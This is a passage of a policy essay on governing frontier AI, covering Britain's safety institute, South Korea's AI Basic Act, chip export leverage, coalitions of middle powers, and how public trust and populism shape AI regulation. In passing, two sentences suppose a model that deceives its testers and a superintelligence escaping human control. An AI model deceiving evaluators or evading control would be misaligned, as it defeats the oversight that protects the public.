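The first of these worries goes back to at least 2024, when a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before publishing any account of its safety tests. Sixty British legislators wrote a letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit, but they could do nothing more. British regulators still have no power to test a model before its release or to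 block it, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* explains.

One argument for keeping the system voluntary is that engineers speak more freely to a scientific partner than to someone who can punish their employer. To address this, the committee proposes leaving testing with the institute and giving the legal powers to a separate regulator. This would protect some of the trust, but a developer might still hesitate to show the institute a flaw if the regulator could use the result to stop a release.

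### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its law first. The National Assembly adopted the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, three weeks after the president's failed attempt to impose martial law, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Its main duties are these:

- *Large models.* Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California uses, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the science ministry. The model must also meet other conditions, such as using the most advanced technology.
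- *Important decisions.* Companies whose AI affects matters such as medical care, hiring or loans must manage the risks, explain the results where they can and keep people in charge.
- *Generated content.* Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label what it produces.
- *Foreign companies.* A company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country.

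The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which OpenAI takes in as revenue every 13 seconds. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The early effects of South Korea's AI act were mostly on Korean companies. When the act took effect, officials said no model anywhere yet met all the conditions for its duties on large models. In a survey weeks earlier, 98% of 101 Korean AI startups had no system in place to comply. No frontier developer is known to have changed how it tests or releases a model because of the act.

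South Korea's AI Basic Act gives OpenAI and Google much less reason to change than DeepSeek had in 2025. DeepSeek was losing potential Korean users until it satisfied the country's data protection authority.

### Machines, chips and memory

A few smaller countries do control something that every frontier developer needs. An AI chip passes through several of them before a developer can use it:

1. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the only machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. One costs around $200 million or more. Its mirrors come from Germany and its light source from San Diego.
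2. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture the processors that Nvidia and others design.
3. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
4. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres, where developers use them.

In principle, the Dutch government could allow ASML to sell chipmaking machines to TSMC only if TSMC's chips went to data centres whose customers accept outside safety tests. TSMC would have to pass the condition on to Nvidia, and Nvidia to the cloud companies. This would take effect slowly, because TSMC could keep using the machines it already has. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would work faster. Taiwan could act more directly by setting conditions on the chips themselves.

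The Dutch parliament could pass a law to this effect, but only within EU rules on exporting goods with both civil and military uses. Those rules let member countries add their own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. Lawyers could argue that loss of control over AI threatens public security. In practice, ministers decide on export licences and parliament debates their decisions afterwards.

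Past decisions suggest that the United States has had more say than either. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. American officials lobbied against the sale, the licence expired in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. Under further American pressure, the Netherlands restricted exports of some older machines in 2023. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 because Washington had extended its rules to foreign chips made with American equipment. These cases show that export controls can bind the most important companies in the supply chain. But those controls followed American policy, and a Dutch condition aimed at OpenAI would go against it.

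When smaller countries acted for their own reasons, they soon backed down. In September 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its office there, then suspended the restrictions two days later. That month the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the company was moving technology and production to China. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and Honda had to cut car production because it ran short of simple chips. After seven weeks, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

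Retaliation by the United States could do far more damage, so neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is likely to try this alone. Without the light sources from San Diego, ASML could not finish its most advanced machines. ASML is the most valuable company in the Netherlands, with sales of about €33 billion in 2025. The American companies that need the chips would suffer too, which gives Washington some reason to negotiate. Taiwan would risk its safety, since it depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

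### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers are countries with substantial economies that cannot match the United States or China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them in January 2026 to act together. He said that on AI they should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies.

Proposals for doing this vary in ambition. The British legislators who supported Sobel's bill want a "coalition of the willing" to work against superintelligence. Byrne's committee is collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety. A smaller step would be for government testing institutes to accept one another's results, so that a developer that passed a test in London would not have to repeat it in Tokyo. Ten of these institutes, including the American one, formed a network in 2024. Another idea is a shared laboratory, like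 the one European countries built for particle physics, which would give its members their own frontier model. It would be expensive because it would have to compete with OpenAI's spending on computing.

A coalition could succeed where one country fails. Suppose that independent safety tests would cost a developer $650 million a year, mostly because of delayed releases, and that it earns a profit of $100 million a year in each of ten countries. If one country threatened to close its market unless the developer accepted the tests, refusing would cost the developer $100 million a year, less than the tests would. If all ten countries made the threat together, refusing would cost it $1 billion a year, more than the tests would.

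| Countries making the threat | Profit at risk | Cost of the tests | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $650 million | Leave |
| 6 | $600 million | $650 million | Leave |
| 7 | $700 million | $650 million | Accept the tests |
| 10 | $1,000 million | $650 million | Accept the tests |

Now suppose that safer models are worth $50 million a year to each country, whether or not it joined the threat, and that joining costs it $20 million in American tariffs. If all ten countries join, each gains $30 million. If one leaves, it gains the full $50 million, because the other nine still succeed and it avoids the tariffs. Every member therefore has a reason to leave. The threat still works if three leave, but if a fourth does, it fails and nobody gets safer models.

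If exactly seven countries remain, each has a reason to stay because leaving would cost it the $30 million. The developer can outweigh that loss by offering one of them a data centre worth $40 million a year.

Governments could reduce this problem with an agreement that takes effect only once seven countries have signed, so that no country faces the tariffs in a coalition too small to succeed. Members could also share the cost of the tariffs or penalise any country that leaves. The European Union already avoids much of the problem because a single law binds its 27 members. A new coalition would have to guess how many countries it needed, because only the developer knows how much the tests would cost it.

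### Dependence on the United States

Sceptics doubt that American allies would make such a threat, because they depend on the United States for technology and defence. Amazon and Microsoft each have 30% to 40% of the British cloud market, according to Britain's competition authority, and the most capable AI models are also American. Britain's nuclear submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the United States, and about 28,500 American troops help defend South Korea. The American government has used other countries' need for its technology as a bargaining tool. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with Britain during disputes over trade and a British tax on digital companies.

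Cyberattacks are making Britain more dependent on American AI models. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. British hospitals and banks may need the latest American models to find their security flaws before attackers do. A developer could respond to a strict law by delaying the release of those models in Britain. The US government could also cut off access, as its suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June suggests.

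Some supporters of regulation say Britain should build more of its own technology. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd suggests using open-weight models and greatly expanding data centres, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Using open-weight models would protect Britain if a company withdrew its model, because nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the new data centres would still need chips from Nvidia.

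More immediately, a modest law would give companies little reason to leave. Britain could start by making compulsory the tests that nine companies agreed to in 2023, which would require little new from them if they have kept their word. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI now says governments should impose mandatory safety requirements on frontier developers, although large companies can afford such rules more easily than small rivals can. Trump might still object to a British law that OpenAI accepted, but he would find it harder to present it as an attack on American companies. The committee also wants a power to halt training or block a release. The dependence argument is much stronger against that power, which Britain would struggle to use against a developer in California.

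## Whether distrust and populism weaken or strengthen control of AI

A government that risks American tariffs to get AI safety tests must justify that risk to voters, many of whom distrust it. Populist politicians compete for these voters, some by attacking AI companies and others by attacking the officials who would regulate them. Whether this weakens or strengthens control of AI depends on how far trust has fallen, what people want done about AI, and whom they blame.

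### Trust is low, but it is not falling everywhere

In late 2025, 40% of people in 33 mostly rich democracies trusted their national government and 43% did not, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). Respondents gave a score from 0 to 10, and the OECD counts 6 or more as trust. In the countries with data for all three surveys, the average share who trusted their government barely changed: it was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025.

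Trust in government changed much more in some countries. In Japan it rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, and in South Korea it fell sharply and then recovered to above its 2021 level. Between 2023 and 2025, trust fell in France, Greece, Chile and Slovakia.

Trust also depends on the institution.

| Institution | People who trust it, OECD average, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Armed forces | 66% |
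| Police | 63% |
| Courts | 54% |
| Local government | 46% |
| National civil service | 45% |
| National government | 40% |
| National parliament | 37% |
| Political parties | 26% |

The institutions that would write an AI law rank near the bottom of this table, below the civil servants and courts that would enforce it. Trust in parliament depends heavily on whether people think they have a say in what the government does. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026) shows that 65% of people who think they have a say trust their parliament, compared with 19% of those who don't.

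Across the world's democracies, trust in parliaments fell by roughly 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 12.

The American decline is much older and steeper. In 1958, 73% of Americans trusted Washington to do the right thing at least most of the time. The figure peaked at 77% in 1964 and had fallen to 36% by 1974 (Pew Research Center, 2025). By September 2025 it was 17% (Washington Examiner, *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*, 2026). The OECD's question produces a higher figure. When the Partnership for Public Service asked it of Americans in spring 2026, 27% trusted the federal government, which would rank the United States 31st of 39 countries (*How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*).

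Part of this distrust is dislike of whoever is in power. According to *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025), only 9% of Democrats trusted the federal government in 2025, the lowest figure Pew has recorded for them, while 26% of Republicans did, up from 11% under President Biden.

The UN is more popular than most national governments, but its reputation has recently worsened. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that 55% of adults in the median country had a favourable opinion of it. Since Pew's previous surveys in 2024 or 2025, that share fell in ten countries, including Nigeria (from 80% to 63%) and South Korea (from 74% to 61%), and rose only in Sri Lanka. Among Americans, 76% of liberals but only 35% of conservatives view the UN favourably, so the Trump administration risks little support among its own voters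 by rejecting UN governance of AI.

Populist parties have grown over the same decades. The PopuList, a database run by political scientists, classifies European parties as populist, far left or far right. Parties in at least one of these categories won about 12% of the European vote in the early 1990s, 20% in the early 2000s and 32% by 2022. These figures include some far-left and far-right parties that aren't populist. Viktor Valgarðsson, who led a large study of trust, told ScienceBlog that low political trust tends to go with support for populists. Each could cause the other, because populist leaders also teach their supporters to distrust institutions.

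### What the public wants done about AI

In a poll published on October 8, 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

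The parties may be diverging on the pace of AI development. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought development was too fast. Four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a much smaller gap. The two pollsters use different methods, which could explain the change. But Trump had spent September arguing against a slowdown, and some Republicans may have adopted his view.

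Respondents to a September poll wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). A politician can therefore find a majority for caution or for speed, depending on whether the question mentions China. But when voters had to choose between the two in a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

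AI regulation has more bipartisan support than most other economic rules. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of a representative sample of Americans agreed in April 2025 that the government should strictly regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Party made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for ideology, age, income and other characteristics.

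Republicans and Democrats agree more about regulating AI than about regulating business in general, according to a poll for Demand Progress (2025), a group that campaigns for AI rules. Asked what worried them more about government regulation of business, 61% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats gave opposite answers. On AI, 62% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats worried more that the government would not regulate it enough. Demand Progress may have chosen questions that favour its position, but that would less easily explain the difference between the two results.

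### Whom people trust to regulate it

In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with the highest share in India and the lowest in Greece (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, 2025). In the same survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025). The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that people who liked the EU, the United States or China in general also trusted it more on AI. These answers are therefore probably weak evidence about the rules themselves.

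The OECD got a lower figure with a different question. In its *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026), 42% of respondents thought it likely that their government would regulate new technologies such as AI "appropriately to help businesses and citizens use them responsibly". The OECD counts people who chose the middle of its scale separately, and its sample leaves out India and several other countries where trust is high.

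In the United States, confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively depends on who is president. Pew asked Americans about it in 2024, when Biden was president, and again in February 2026. The table shows the share who had little or no confidence. The 2024 figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), and the later party figures come from Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
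|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |

Americans trusted companies only slightly more than the government, with 59% having little or no confidence in them to develop AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). When Fox News asked voters to name one overseer for AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry came first only because the 61% who preferred public oversight disagreed about who should do it.

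### Does distrust of government reduce support for rules?

Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that distrust makes people want more government control. Distrust could still weaken control of AI by making people unwilling to give governments new powers, but no published study is known to have measured this effect directly. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared trust and regulation across countries, using survey answers from individuals as well. Where people trusted each other less, governments regulated more, and people wanted more regulation even if they believed that officials were corrupt. The explanation is that people who expect companies to cheat prefer bad regulation to none.

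American opinion on AI fits this. Pew found in 2026 that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In the same weeks, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate it. If both polls describe the same population, at least 32% of Americans (67 + 65 − 100) must hold both views.

Distrust may matter more when rules require sacrifices from voters. The political scientist Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that Americans who distrust the government mainly turn against programmes that require them to make sacrifices for other people. An audit of OpenAI would require no sacrifice from most voters, but a long pause in AI development might, if it delayed medical treatments or reduced the value of pension funds that own AI shares. Voters who doubt that officials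 are competent have good reason to refuse such a sacrifice, so governments need trust most for the more demanding measures.

### Do populist governments weaken the bodies that would enforce rules?

Rules also need inspectors, and populist governments may drive them out. The best evidence comes from *A Costly Commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2024), which used data from more than 8,000 Italian municipalities over more than 20 years. It compared towns where a populist narrowly won the mayoral election with towns where one narrowly lost, because very close elections are decided almost by chance. Under populist mayors, more senior officials left, mostly because the mayor forced them out, and the share of staff with postgraduate degrees dropped sharply. More public contracts also ran over budget.

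An AI regulator would depend heavily on the kind of staff these mayors lost, although town halls don't test frontier models. The American record on AI partly fits this pattern. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That June, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it did not close the centre, and a year later the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. Trump has been much more willing to remove rules that limit his officials' discretion than to give up the power to intervene.

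Mainstream politicians, like populists, weaken or postpone AI rules. Britain's Labour government has not introduced the AI law it promised, and nearly all members of the European Parliament supported delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Governments of any kind may hesitate to regulate when they fear losing investment.

### Does distrust of elites turn against AI companies?

Distrust could also strengthen control of AI if voters see its developers as part of the elite, as many Americans do. In the Demand Progress poll, 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to give safety enough priority.

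The same voters also suspect the government of serving these companies. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans don’t trust Trump* reports that in March 2026, 78% of Americans said a few big interests run the government in Washington. Across the OECD, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to refuse a corporation that asked for a policy harmful to society. Such voters might accept an AI law but assume that industry wrote it, as industry partly did in California and New York.

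Academic studies offer weaker support for a link between distrust and hostility to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes and found that people often judge an AI system by how much they trust the institution behind it. A patient who trusts a hospital is more likely to trust its diagnostic software. This suggests that distrust of an institution extends to its technology, but most of the research is based on surveys, which cannot establish causation.

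Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, used answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to see which attitudes predict whether someone thinks AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor, ahead of any kind of trust. When they sorted people into 11 groups with similar values, the share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2%, so most of the disagreement was within the groups. They also suggest that distrust may make AI more attractive. Someone who thinks local officials are corrupt may prefer a machine to decide on a building permit. They cannot test this with their data, and their survey question doesn't cover regulation.

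How people act on their distrust is better evidence than how they answer general questions. In an exit poll, more than half of American voters said data centres influenced their choice for Congress, and nearly every local measure to restrict the centres passed. But voters have so far acted mainly against data centres near their homes, and few have had a chance to vote on how OpenAI tests its models.

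### How populists differ on AI

Politicians with similar complaints about elites want very different things from AI policy.

| Politician or party | Elite they attack most | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, American right | Silicon Valley's leaders and "globalists" | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees, and let states keep their AI laws |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Large technology companies | Make developers submit advanced models to federal evaluation, and ban AI companions for children |
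| Bernie Sanders, American left | Billionaires | Halt new AI data centres, ban superintelligence, and use gains from automation to shorten the working week |
| Trump administration | Civil servants, universities and the media | Rely on voluntary promises and override state laws |
| Brothers of Italy, governing party | Left-wing and European elites | Punish harmful deepfakes with prison and invest public money in AI companies |
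| Five Star Movement, Italian opposition | Established parties | Voted against that Italian law, and has long backed income support as machines replace workers |

The American right is the most divided. The White House supported a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Bannon campaigned against it on his *War Room* show in 2025. That September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Congress hasn't passed it.

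The Trump administration has meanwhile grown closer to the industry. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. According to their account, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the company's directors to take him back, and the directors reinstated him 11 days later. It is hard to present Huang as an outsider wronged by a corrupt elite, but Trump judges business leaders largely by their loyalty and usefulness to him.

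In Italy, two populist parties took opposite sides on an AI law. Brothers of Italy, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, led the coalition that passed it in September 2025. The law allows prison terms of one to five years for spreading deepfakes that cause unjust harm, requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI, and provides for up to €1 billion of investment in AI and other technology companies. It leaves regulation of frontier developers to the EU's AI Act.

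Populists propose such different policies because they share an accusation against elites but choose remedies based on their other beliefs. Sanders, a socialist, sees AI as a way for owners to take more from workers, so he wants to restrict the owners. Bannon and Hawley are nationalists who see AI companies as a threat to work, religion and the family. Trump is also a nationalist, but he sees the companies as a weapon against China. Poll respondents who want AI to slow down and the United States to stay ahead of China face the same conflict between restricting the companies and competing with China.

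Office also affects how freely politicians can oppose the AI industry. A president gets the credit for a stock market boom and the blame if it ends, while a senator or a podcaster can attack Nvidia with little political risk. Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis have been freer than Trump to oppose the industry because they answer for electricity bills and children's safety in their own states but not for competition with China.

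### Whether populist pressure produces rules

The best precedent for populist regulation is the American campaign against the railways. In the 1870s angry farmers persuaded Illinois and other Midwestern states to limit what railways and grain warehouses could charge. The Supreme Court upheld these laws in 1877, but in 1886 it barred states from regulating interstate railway traffic. Congress responded a year later by creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency. Although the farmers did not know how to run a railway, they made regulation politically safe, starting with the states when the federal government would not act.

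Without Bannon's supporters, Senator Marsha Blackburn and 17 Republican governors, Congress might well have suspended the states' AI laws in 2025, before California passed SB 53. A campaign that only left-wing groups supported would have had much less effect on a Republican Senate. Populist pressure also makes it harder for industry to use money to weaken rules, because a company can hire former regulators and fund think tanks but can't easily buy the support of several million people who are angry about their electricity bills.

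Popular anger can get a law passed, but effective enforcement takes specialists, money and sustained attention, which voters rarely demand. In the railway case, the new commission had weak powers and lost repeatedly in court, and Congress did not let it set maximum rates until 1906, almost 20 years after its creation.

Populist measures on AI have also been unstable. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules in 2025, and his administration then asked developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026. Companies have little reason to build costly testing departments for rules that may soon change. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott welcomed data centres, then paused new ones three months before an election.

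Other measures are poorly targeted if the purpose is to control frontier AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he considers left-wing bias. Local caps on data centres apply equally to video services and AI developers. Measures like these address things that voters can see or that annoy them, whereas voters don't object to a model that deceives its testers until something goes wrong.

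So far, populist pressure has been better at stopping things than at creating them. It helped to save the state laws and has blocked data centres, but the laws that require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents came mostly from specialists, lawyers and safety groups. The two efforts can help each other. SB 53 might not have survived without a mass movement, although Scott Wiener did not need one to write it.

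### Repairing institutions, and whether there is time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for reforming institutions instead of preparing for an all-powerful AI or defending the status quo. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think its effects will arrive more slowly, as people and organisations change. This would leave time to make institutions more capable. They also regard resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, as the most neglected protection against AI's risks.

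Resilience has one advantage over every form of influence that depends on leverage: it doesn't require a developer's cooperation. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from an AI-assisted attack, whether the attacker used a model from California or one that anyone can download. Even a country with a small market and no frontier developer can prepare its hospitals in this way.

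The reply is that reform will come too late, because OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The argument that organisations change slowly also fits a hospital or a ministry better than OpenAI, which can give its own researchers a new model as soon as it works. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. If it did, and the superintelligence escaped human control, backup systems in hospitals would offer little protection.

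The trust surveys give some idea of how long it takes to rebuild trust. Japan's 22-point rise took four years, but Greece is less encouraging. More than half of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004, but only 7% did in 2012, during the debt crisis, and the figure never passed 37% between then and 2020. The OECD notes that trust has since lagged behind improvements in the economy and public services.

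The OECD also found that people who think their government bases decisions on good evidence are 6 percentage points more likely to trust it than otherwise similar people who don't, one of the strongest links in the survey. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a government could sensibly start by hiring engineers to check what OpenAI tells it and publish their findings. These checks would be useful even if trust did not improve.

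Governments do not need to finish such reforms before they regulate, since many people who distrust government want rules now. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress roughly follows this order, because its emergency powers would begin well before most of its other measures. But someone would have to recognise an emergency before the government could issue an emergency order, and at first the government would depend largely on what developers chose to tell it.
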